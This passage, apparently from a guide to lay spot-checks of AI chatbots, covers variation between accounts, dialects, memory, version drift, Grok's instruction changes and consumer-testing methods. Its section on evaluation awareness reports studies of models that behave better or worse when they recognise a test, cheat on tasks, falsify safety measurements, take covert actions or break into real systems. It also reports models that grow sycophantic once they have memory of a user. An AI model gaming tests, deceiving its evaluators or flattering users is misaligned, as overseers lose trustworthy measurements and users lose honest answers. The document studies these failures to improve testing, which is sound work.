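Companies may also test a change on a small share of users, who usually can't tell whether they are in the experiment. Wang, Baumann and colleagues couldn't observe such experiments, but they checked whether accounts on the same plan behaved alike. They gave 200 questions about social bias to three accounts for each of four systems. Claude Haiku's accounts scored 83.2%, 84.0% and 82.8%, and ChatGPT's scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%. None of the differences was statistically reliable.

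That is mildly reassuring for a tester with one ordinary account. But if a company runs an experiment on 5% of users, a tester with three accounts would have none of them included about 86% of the time. Multiple-choice questions also might not reveal a change in how a chatbot talks to someone in distress.

### How the user writes

Location and language can also change the answer. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (2026), Lipphardt and colleagues translated unsafe requests into 12 languages and put them to 15 models from 13 locations. The models' strictness varied more with location on political subjects than on other subjects. A clean result in English from one country is therefore weak evidence about the same question in Turkish or Hindi.

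Differences within English can matter just as much. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. They started with questions that Amazon had suggested or said its customers were asking, and used software to rewrite them in five other varieties of English, including African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They also made versions with typos and versions without capital letters or punctuation. They typed all 720 prompts into the mobile app from a new account, and cleared the chat history after each one.

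Rufus gave significantly more incorrect replies to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the original questions. Part of this gap came from the verb "to be", which African American and Singaporean English often leave out, as in "This jacket machine washable?" When questions about a particular product included the verb, Rufus answered 6 of 108 incorrectly (6%). When otherwise identical questions left it out, Rufus responded to 25 of 36 (69%) by searching for other products instead of answering.

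The 36 prompts were variations on a few questions, so 69% is a rough figure, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap this wide. The researchers caution that software wrote the dialect versions. Their results are evidence of worse service for software-written dialect, and real speakers may phrase their shopping questions differently. Amazon was also still testing and updating Rufus at the time.

A tester who writes in standard English could have asked Rufus about a hundred jackets and reported that it nearly always answers correctly. That report would have been accurate for people who write like the tester. The same could happen with the homework assistant if the teacher types "Solve 3x + 5 = 20" and a pupil types "whats x here 3x+5=20". The teacher can check this in a few minutes by retyping the worksheet questions as pupils would write them. Using pupils' own messages would be better, since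 a teacher's imitation has the same weakness as the researchers' software.

### Real and declared ages

OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* says ChatGPT should respond differently to a 15-year-old than to an adult. A test account with a stated age of 13 therefore shows how the company treats users it knows are children.

Many teenagers presumably don't give their real age, so the protections for these teenagers depend on how well OpenAI can guess it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety* lists signals including how long the account has existed, the usual times of activity and patterns of use over time. A researcher who opens a new account with a false adult age can't quickly produce months of after-school chats, so the account is a poor test of whether the system would recognise a real teenager.

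According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an updated age prediction may move an account from the adult version to the teen version. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's New Age Radar* reports that the system applies the stricter treatment when it isn't confident. The system has little information about a new account, so an adult reporter using one might see more refusals than a long-standing adult user would.

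### A new account and an old one

Most careful testers open a new account so that their own history doesn't affect the replies. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Angelina Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) examined what this leaves out by asking 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to log in to their own accounts, paste in 13 prompts and copy back the replies. They also sent the prompts repeatedly through the API to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the models they had asked the participants to use.

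The replies varied much more between real users. When asked to recommend five companies, the API included Tesla 93% of the time, but users' own accounts included it only 35%. On one medical question with four possible answers, at least one account gave each answer. The researchers had chosen questions whose answers already varied through the API, so this doesn't mean people usually get different facts. The comparison also mixes the effects of personal history with those of the app itself.

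A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of a user's history. Angelina Wang and colleagues gave models old conversations from WildChat, or a short description of an invented user, before asking 514 general-knowledge questions. They ran the models through the API, so the app could not affect the results. For every simulated user, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than its lowest score without any history.

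Personal history also seems to make some models more agreeable. For Jain, Park and colleagues' *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), 38 American college students each sent a chatbot an average of 90 messages over two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal disputes, with and without information from those chats, and an AI judge recorded whether each reply found any fault with the person asking. Adding a memory profile, a summary of what the chats revealed about the student, increased replies that found no fault by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini.

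GPT-5.1 showed no significant change, so a newer or different model may not have this weakness. The researchers also used the API with profiles they made themselves, and a company's own memory feature may store different information. Some of the effect didn't depend on knowing the user, since Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after artificial conversations that had nothing to do with the student.

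A new account is therefore a good test of what a new user meets on the first day. It also makes it easier for two testers to compare results, since neither account has a personal history. If the homework assistant keeps no memory and every pupil starts with a new school account, the teacher's check closely matches what pupils will get. A new account is much less informative about a chatbot that a teenager has used every night for a year. That chatbot may have become more likely to agree with the teenager, but it may also protect them better. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, for example, ChatGPT's alerts to parents arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversation.

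Testing in the teenager's own account would get closer to what the teenager sees. But if memory is on, the chatbot may store a parent's invented questions about self-harm as information about the child, which could affect its replies long after the test.

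## Do AI models behave differently when they recognise a test?

Even if the teacher uses an account just like the pupils', the model may recognise the conversation as a test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. The teacher would learn little about how the homework assistant treats pupils if it gave hints to people who seemed to be testing it and full solutions to everyone else.

To react to a test, a model has to detect it and then reply differently because of it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses that researchers should distinguish between detecting a test, saying so and acting on it. A model can detect a test without mentioning it, or mention it and still give the same answer. Studies of evaluation awareness often seem to contradict each other when they have measured different things.

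### Telling tests from real conversations

The most direct way to measure whether a model can recognise a test is to show it a conversation and ask whether it came from one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 conversations, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each conversation, such as whether the person asking already seemed to know what a good answer would look like. The conversation's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

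The researchers report the results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

These figures probably overstate how well a model detects tests unprompted, because the question itself raises the possibility of a test. Li and colleagues therefore treat them as an upper limit. They also found that every model rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most lifelike, so the scores depend partly on which model wrote the replies.

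Smaller models are worse at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models, and only 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, below the 0.819 that an earlier study reported for people. Training a model to follow instructions improved detection more reliably than making it larger did.

Some of these models had learned to recognise only exam format. The researchers showed this with a second set of prompts, where some real requests looked like exam questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.644 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing. It labelled nearly everything in exam format as a test, including the real requests. A model like this could mistake a pupil's neatly typed equation for a test and miss a reporter's test written in a chatty style.

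Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, reused 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025). In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The researchers used the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two to build a probe, which measures how far a new prompt shifts that activity in the same direction. In all six open models they studied, the probe could distinguish test questions from real WildChat messages, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best point in the model. Test questions and chat messages also differ in style, so the probe may have partly detected that difference.

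### What models write about being tested

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can search it for remarks such as "this appears to be a test". Heidari and colleagues gave their six models 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, three times each, and had another model look for such remarks. It found none in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs. The prompts that the probe rated most test-like were hardly more likely to draw a remark. The absence of such remarks is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't detected a test.

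In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied how such remarks arise during training. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI, which also published the post. They use "metagaming" for any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor a task, whether or not the model concludes that it is being tested. While OpenAI was training its o3 model to solve harder problems, the share of safety tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. That stage of training included no safety tests.

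Later training made some of this reasoning disappear, but the researchers can't yet explain why. In one test, the model had to record safety measurements that exceeded a limit and could falsify them to avoid a penalty. Between the late stage of that training and the released version of o3, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned either to behave well for the right reasons or to stop writing down its reasoning about monitoring.

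The same doubt applies to newer models. Forkast reports that Apollo found stated awareness of a safety test in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% from a development version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may detect fewer tests or just mention them less often. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose within a few months from almost nothing to nearly the level of American models.

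A lay tester can rarely use this method. OpenAI, for example, doesn't show ChatGPT users the full reasoning its models write before answering.

### Does recognising a test change the answer?

Researchers can test whether awareness affects behaviour by keeping a request the same and changing only what the model is told about the situation. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. They sent each request once on its own and four more times with different notes about who might be watching.

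When the note announced a formal safety evaluation, the models refused 13.8 percentage points more of the harmful requests on average, and 10.6 points more in English. Refusals rose in all 24 combinations of model and language. A note saying only that the company logged replies to improve its product raised refusals by 2.5 points. The models also refused more harmless requests when told about the evaluation, but only by 3.9 points.

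Any reminder that the answer matters would probably produce some of the improvement seen when models recognise a test. In one experiment, Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, and on average the models complied with 18.0%. Compliance fell to 13.2% when a note said that a grader would assess the reply, and to 12.2% when the note said that the situation was real. If the models had been behaving well only for tests, the second note should have made them comply more.

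Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) reach a more reassuring conclusion in *Evaluation awareness in language models has limited effect on behaviour*. They intervened in the models' reasoning. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or removing statements about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

This is good evidence that the remark usually doesn't affect the answer. It is weaker evidence that detecting the test doesn't affect it, because deleting a sentence from the reasoning doesn't remove whatever in the prompt revealed the test. The same summary cites an experiment with the opposite result, in which adding or removing such reasoning changed how often models took covert actions (Schoen and colleagues, 2025). They measured secret misconduct, and a model may have more reason to consider who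 is watching when it acts secretly than when it answers a question.

Results from older models may also not apply to the newest ones. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable in a situation designed to tempt them to cheat on a task. In some runs, peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it, but Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative, and these figures cover one situation. But a drop that large would make a clean test result nearly useless for predicting what the model does when nothing suggests a test.

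Anthropic's figures also point to growing awareness. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that the company examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated safety tests. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped one of its choices, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Readers can't correct the test results without this information.

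### Careful or careless

Li and colleagues point out that a model that recognises a test might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it infers that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Both seem to happen. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites an experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), who strengthened or weakened models' internal signals of being tested. This changed the models' safety behaviour, but the size and direction of the change differed from model to model.

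In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), OpenAI examined how six of its models handled warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six handled them less well in safety tests than in comparable real work. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong idea of what the test was for.

Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, which fits Knecht and colleagues' result. Telling them the purpose of the test shifted their success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct or wrong. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would have obeyed in real use.

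*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar result for harmful requests to Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. The model's compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when its reasoning described the request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described the request as a test of its limits.

Careless behaviour can do real damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. In some cases they did so while writing that their surroundings were simulated, though Anthropic now doubts they sincerely believed this.

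If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, a spot-check is more likely to give false reassurance. If it is less careful, false alarms are more likely, because a chatbot might write a dangerous diet for an invented 13-year-old that it would have refused to write for a real one. In either case, a transcript containing the diet shows that the product can write one, and a real child could send the same words. A failure rate is harder to defend, because the transcript usually doesn't show whether the model detected a test or whether that made it more or less careful.

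### Does a spot-check look like a test?

No published study appears to have measured how often models recognise lay spot-checks. The closest evidence comes from Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, who compared formal tests with real ChatGPT conversations and with the replayed conversations they use to forecast a new model's behaviour. They took three measurements on GPT-5.2:

| Measurement | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Formal tests |
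|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, called it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning said that this was a safety test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The reasoning discussed grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

Formal tests are easy to spot mainly because of their format. According to Williams and colleagues, the model relied largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py". A lay tester who types into the ordinary app avoids many of these signs, because the company's usual hidden instructions are in place and the tester writes in sentences instead of pasting in a benchmark item.

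The model wrongly classified 5.38% of real conversations as tests. The researchers read examples of these, but did not count them by type, and report that many came from users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. The first group is worrying because it closely resembles the people who run lay spot-checks, and the model was arguably right to classify their conversations as tests.

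The model may still fail to recognise most lay checks. If one in five ChatGPT conversations were an informal trial or a school assignment, and these accounted for every false alarm, the model would have called only about 27% of them tests. The true share of such conversations is unknown, so the recognition rate could be much higher or lower. The rate also applies to a model asked to look for tests, whereas a model replying to a teacher receives only the teacher's question.

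The other group of false alarms is mildly reassuring for the homework assistant. If pupils' real assignments also look like tests, the model may have trouble telling the teacher's check from pupils' ordinary use. Any effect that looking like a test has on its answers would then apply to both.

Checks of how a chatbot responds to a user in crisis are probably easier for it to recognise as tests. In CCDH's *Fake Friend* test, testers used new accounts for invented teenagers and followed a prepared script, raising self-harm or alcohol within minutes. Many real teenagers would probably mention something else first or take weeks to raise the subject, though some may raise it as quickly. An abrupt, extreme and neatly worded request is much more like the items in formal safety tests than a question about fractions is.

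Inventing more background for the teenager may do little to disguise the test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that implausible tasks gave tests away to open models more than unrealistic settings did. Those tests placed models in scenarios where they could act against their users' or employers' interests, so the result may not apply to chats. If it does, a tester would gain more from choosing a question someone would really ask than from adding details such as the name of the teenager's school.

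An invented character can also be unconvincing. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared real people with AI-simulated users talking to the same models. On a ten-point scale for how much they repeated details of their own identity, the simulated users averaged 3.62 and the real people 1.36. The simulated users also agreed with the chatbot much more readily. An adult playing a teenager might similarly overdo it, for instance by giving an age in the first sentence. *PRISM-X* didn't check whether models notice these habits, but a tester could easily avoid them.

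A lack of history is probably a weak sign of a test by itself, because every new user starts without any. Memory could be a stronger sign. If a tester runs the same check 30 times in one account with memory switched on, the chatbot may store notes about a user who keeps asking about overdoses in slightly different words. With memory off, nothing from earlier chats carries over to a new one.

As a rough calculation, if a model recognises 27% of lay checks, and recognition raises refusals by the 13.8 points that Garg and colleagues measured, the average refusal rate would rise by less than four points. Ten or even 100 runs would not reveal a difference that small. The figures come from different models, and Garg and colleagues announced the test outright in a note, which a lay tester wouldn't do. For an ordinary product check, too few runs and unrepresentative questions are probably bigger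 problems than evaluation awareness. That may not hold for scripted requests that a model recognises nearly every time, or for a model that responds to signs of a test as strongly as Fable 5.2 seems to.

### A special version for the leaderboard

A company can also recognise a test and prepare for it, so that testers get a different product from everyone else. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and entered one on LMArena, a public leaderboard where users compare two models' replies and vote for the better one. It ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta had labelled the entry "experimental", but many people assumed it was the model they could download. The public version lacked the lively, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard replies.

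LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder (2025) writes that the model's replies were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, which suggested that Meta had tuned it for the leaderboard. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena changed its rules and tested the ordinary version, which did worse than several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews. Meta said that it often tests different versions and had optimised the customised one for conversation.

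Meta knew where the voters would be and what they tended to like, so its model did not need to recognise a test, unlike the cars whose software detected an emissions test. The voters mostly judged short exchanges by general impression, much as a parent does after a few minutes with a chatbot, and a more appealing style was enough to win many of them over.

A lay tester who uses the public app has some protection against this, because the company would have to pick that person out from millions of users. A reporter who accepts a demonstration account from the company has less protection, as does a school that judges a tool by a trial version the seller has set up. The teacher is better off opening the homework assistant through the same login page as the pupils, without telling the company about the check.

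## How long does a result stay true?

Suppose the teacher tests the homework assistant in September and gets ten good hints. By January, the product may behave differently, even though its name and login page are the same. This is called version drift, and it can happen with or without an announcement.

Drift affects some claims more than others. "On 3 September the assistant gave away an answer" will always be true, but an update could make "the assistant can give away answers" false. A failure rate can go out of date whenever the product changes, and readers usually can't tell when it has changed.

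### What can change behind a name

A company can change an AI product without changing its name. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, kept the API name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in nineteen months. A company can retrain a model or compress it to cut running costs. It can also leave the model alone and change the layers around it. The layers listed in *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) are hidden instructions, filters, search, tools, routing and the amount of reasoning the model may do.

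Companies announce new models more reliably than they announce changes in behaviour. Of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, eight publish release notes, but only two mark which changes affect safety. Seven of the nine run a chatbot, and none of the seven discloses which dated version of its model the chatbot uses.

Lasting changes seem to be common. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) monitored 53 commercial access points for programmers over 23 days and found persistent changes in eight. They looked for prompts on which a model's two most probable first words were almost tied. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so replies that used to alternate settle on one word. The method costs little to run, but it can't show whether the model has become safer or ruder. It also requires setting the temperature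 to its lowest value, which an app doesn't let users do, and the services sampled were low-priced ones, not famous chatbots.

Some changes are accidents. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's systems that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. The faults went undetected for weeks, even though at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Answers can also change because the web has changed, even if the company has done nothing. Full Fact asked several chatbots about false claims just before publishing its fact checks, then asked again afterwards. Every model that had first said a fake photograph of a broken Ryanair window was real gave the right answer the second time. The chatbots whose answers improved often cited Full Fact's own articles, but a tester who saw the improvement could easily have attributed it to an update.

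### Grok's instructions in 2025

Grok shows how quickly hidden instructions can change a product. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes the February change below, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right* covers most of the others.

| Date in 2025 | Change to Grok's instructions |
|---|---|
| February | An update stopped Grok from naming Elon Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation; xAI reversed it |
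| May | An employee added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa; xAI soon disabled it |
| 6 July | xAI told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers |
| 7 July | An update accidentally added outdated instructions |
| 11 July | xAI told Grok not to trust the mainstream media blindly |
| 15 July | xAI brought back an earlier version that allowed "politically incorrect" answers |

xAI's own account of the July accident, which *Groks instructies* reposts in full, states that the underlying model had not changed. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to other software attached the old instructions to Grok's account on X. Grok began producing extremist replies, and xAI switched the account off 16 hours later. By experimenting with the instructions, xAI traced the trouble to three passages. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct,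 and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. When a thread contained hate speech, Grok added to it. A tester who had checked Grok that afternoon would have missed all of this.

The New York Times measured the slower changes by putting 41 political questions to Grok through the API, using the instructions from different dates. With the May instructions, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 6 July instructions, it answered that data suggested the left had been. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right and about a third to the left, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A business version of Grok without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, which is good evidence that the instructions were responsible.

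Few testers can rebuild an old version of a product this way. The Times could because xAI had begun publishing Grok's instructions after the incident in May, but that record was incomplete. Willison points out that the published history is missing the sentence about offending people, which xAI blamed for the July accident. If other live instructions were missing too, the Times's reconstructions were only approximate.

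### Did GPT-4 get worse?

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of drift, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In its tests, accuracy in telling whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%. The June version answered 5% of 100 sensitive questions, down from 21%, and 22% of questions from opinion surveys, down from 98%. Some headlines said ChatGPT was getting stupider.

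Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model can change its behaviour without losing a capability. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. When they tried 500 non-prime numbers without small factors, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". Testing only primes had made this change in guessing look like a collapse in mathematical ability.

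The figures of 84% and 51% come from a later version of the study, which tested equally many primes and composites, so the objection doesn't explain the whole drop. But the added composites were often easy to rule out as primes, since more than half of all composites are even. GPT-4 had also largely stopped writing out its working, even when told to think step by step. That change matters to anyone relying on the answers, but it doesn't show that the model could no longer work them out.

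Depending on the measure, a tester could have used the same programming replies to report that GPT-4 had become much worse or that it had improved. The share of its programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. When the researchers removed the extra text, the share that passed rose from 52% to 70% between the same two versions.

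Chen and colleagues also ran a simple check that many comparisons lack. They asked each version of GPT-3.5 the opinion questions twice, and the answers differed 2.8% of the time for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of the answers changed. Without the repeated runs, it would be impossible to tell how much of that change was due to chance.

### An instrument for measuring drift

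In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) turns this kind of check into a full method. A disposition is a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting being switched off. To measure one, Kaplan gives a model a fixed set of questions and has another model sort the replies into good and bad. One set has 30 questions, each worded six ways, on whether the model would take more resources or access than its task needs.

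Kaplan checks whether the instrument gives consistent results by having every model answer every question twice. On the 30 questions, the two results typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in only two of 40 comparisons, which is what chance alone would produce.

A measure of drift should also be tested on drift of known strength. Kaplan created such drift by training two small open models on 6,000 medical questions and answers and varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The baseline was a version trained only on correct answers, because even harmless training can change how a model behaves.

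The instrument easily detected the strongest dose, which was training Qwen3.5-9B entirely on harmful advice. The model's share of good answers to the 30 questions was 12 points lower than the baseline's. In an earlier trial, an average over seven dispositions barely moved because the change was concentrated in a few of them. A single overall safety score could hide drift in the same way.

Kaplan also calculated the smallest drift that the instrument would detect 80% of the time. That drift was about 3 points for a model that gave good answers 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points on the same questions for less consistent models. For a set of 35 harmful requests without rewordings, it was 11 to 23 points. More questions would let the instrument detect smaller drifts, but a better grader would help very little, because most of the noise comes from the models.

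When Qwen reasoned before answering, the instrument detected no drift on the 30 questions, even with three-quarters of the training answers harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model gave 30 points fewer good answers. A few sentences of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the drift. If larger models behave the same way, a company could expose an old fault by shortening the reasoning to save money. ChatGPT's "Auto" setting, which sometimes skips the longer reasoning, could also give two testers different impressions of the same model.

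Kaplan didn't test closed models or any company's real updates, and the instrument can't detect a change in anything its questions don't cover. Moving an unchanged model to another server shifted the readings by up to about 3 points, so a small difference between two dates may not reflect a change in the model.

### Two small checks, months apart

A check of several hundred replies, like Kaplan's, can miss a shift of several points, and a check of ten can miss much larger shifts. Suppose the assistant gives away the answer in one of ten replies in September and four of ten in January. Even if the true rate was 25% both times, two such checks would differ by three or more failures about one time in five. After one failure in September, the teacher would need to see seven in January for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

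Rare failures are far harder to compare. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version.

A small check is better at detecting change if it repeats one question. If the teacher asks for the solution to the same equation ten times in September and never gets it, getting it five times out of ten in January would be good evidence that the assistant's handling of that equation had changed. The evidence is weaker if the teacher tracked twenty equations and reports only the one that changed, because more comparisons make it more likely that one will show a large difference by chance.

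Repeating the September check on the same evening takes little effort and shows how much the results vary when no time has passed. Kaplan argues that a grader's biases largely cancel out in a comparison, but they do so only if the grader applies the same standard to both sets of replies. A teacher who has become stricter by January should grade the September replies again, mixed in with the new ones.

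Large changes can occur. Kaplan notes that when the Princeton researchers retested GPT-5 under the same API name after two months, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it. But most drift is probably smaller, and two short checks can't distinguish it from chance variation.

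### "They tested an older version"

Companies often respond to a damaging test by saying that it used an old version of the product. Google said this after the test by CCDH and CNN, and again after Full Fact recorded 39 major errors by several chatbots in five months. A Google spokesperson said Full Fact had used "out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel", and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them.

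Google's objection is partly fair, because two of the three Gemini models were from an earlier generation and results from the API may not hold in the app. But the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was from Google's newest generation at the time, and it made seven of the errors on Full Fact's list. Full Fact tested three models because it couldn't tell which one people were getting in the app. Google's retest is also weak evidence that the product had improved, since by then chatbots could probably find Full Fact's corrections online.

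Meta gave a similar reply to Common Sense Media's tests of mental health support. Klein (2025), in *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, quotes a spokesperson saying the tests came before "important updates to make AI safer for teens". The testing took four months, so a company that updates its product often could say this about almost any careful study. The statement included no results from repeating the tests on the updated product.

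The objection that a result is out of date is strongest when the tester chose an old model by name, or when the company can point to a dated change between the test and its publication. A company that raises it still concedes that the finding was true of the version tested, and leaves open whether the new one does better. If the test was done in the app, outsiders usually can't check the objection, because the app doesn't identify the exact version and the old one may no longer be available. The company could settle this by giving the date of the change and running the published questions on both versions.

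An old version may also remain in use elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until September. A small firm's homework assistant could therefore be running on a model its maker has retired.

Companies' own safety reports can also go out of date. Seven of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied publish safety figures, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model now in use is the one in the report. A company that dismisses an outside test because of its age can't reasonably rely on its own report of the same age unless it shows that the product hasn't changed.

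### Fixing the fault or fixing the question

A tester who publishes the exact questions gives the company a list of replies to correct. According to WUSF (2025), a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok then answered "low fertility rates". The new answer proves only that xAI changed the reply to one widely watched question. The Times needed its 41 questions to show that other answers had changed too, and not all in the same direction.

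Some fixes are meant to cover more than the question that prompted them. Willison (2025) describes how xAI responded on 15 July 2025 to two embarrassing behaviours in Grok 4. When asked its surname, Grok had searched the web and found a meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". When asked what it thought about a topic, it had looked up Musk's opinions. xAI added general rules against relying on outside sources about Grok's identity and against taking its views from Musk. xAI later added "even when asked" to the identity rule, which suggests that the first wording had left a gap.

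After the 16-hour accident, xAI tested the repaired system on the posts that had set off the extremist replies and ran other tests. That was a sensible first step, but xAI's statement doesn't include the results, so readers can't tell how Grok handled posts that had never caused trouble.

Independent retests have often found that the fault remained, as Reuters did after X announced its restrictions on Grok's images. Klein reports that companies had changed how their chatbots respond to mentions of suicide and self-harm. Such a narrow fix could explain why the chatbots in Common Sense Media's tests handled blunt messages better than long conversations. However, the testers had no earlier results to show whether the long conversations had improved too.

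A retest can also make a fault seem fixed when nothing has changed. If the homework assistant gives away the answer at random one time in five, a teacher who asks ten questions will probably see about two failures. If the teacher publishes those two and the company retries each one once, there is a 64% chance that neither will fail. The company could then honestly report that it could not reproduce the problem.

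Testers can guard against both problems by keeping some questions secret, chosen at random before they see the replies. Suppose a group asks 30 questions and publishes 20 of them, and the assistant gives away the answer to 16 of the 20 published questions and 8 of the 10 secret ones. After the company announces a fix, the group asks all 30 again. If the assistant now passes all 20 published questions but still fails 7 of the secret ones, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the company has probably fixed little more than the questions it saw.

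## What do older kinds of consumer and undercover testing teach?

Consumer groups and government inspectors faced many of these problems long before chatbots existed. They had to buy products without the maker noticing and retest goods that a company said it had fixed. Researchers have since measured how well several of their methods work, but almost nobody has done this for lay spot-checks of AI.

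### Laptops from an ordinary shop

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit founded in 1936, tries to test the same goods that everyone else buys. According to its *Research & Testing*, its staff and anonymous "secret shoppers" pay the full retail price, and it accepts no free samples for its ratings. A company therefore can't send it a specially prepared unit, as Meta in effect did when it entered a customised Llama 4 on a leaderboard. The shoppers buy some products, such as paint and food, in several parts of the country because they can vary by region.

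The laboratory then treats every product in a category alike. Vox's *Inside Consumer Reports* describes a dishwasher test with a set amount of one detergent, water at 120°F and exactly 120 volts, after which a computer examines images of the bowls pixel by pixel. The testers run each machine at least twice. They may stop there if the results agree, and otherwise they continue testing. Which? also applies one set of tests to a whole category. It rolls heavy barrels across every mattress 30,000 times to imitate about ten years of use, and it asked all six AI tools in its 2025 test the same 40 questions.

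Stopping after two matching results works better for dishwashers than for chatbots, because two runs would usually miss a fault that appears at random one time in ten. Side-by-side comparison is easier to apply to chatbots. A teacher may not know how many finished solutions are too many, but can put the same ten questions to the homework assistant and to the free chatbot that pupils already use. If the free chatbot gives nine finished solutions and the assistant gives one, the assistant is very probably better at withholding answers to questions like these, even if the exact rates are unknown.

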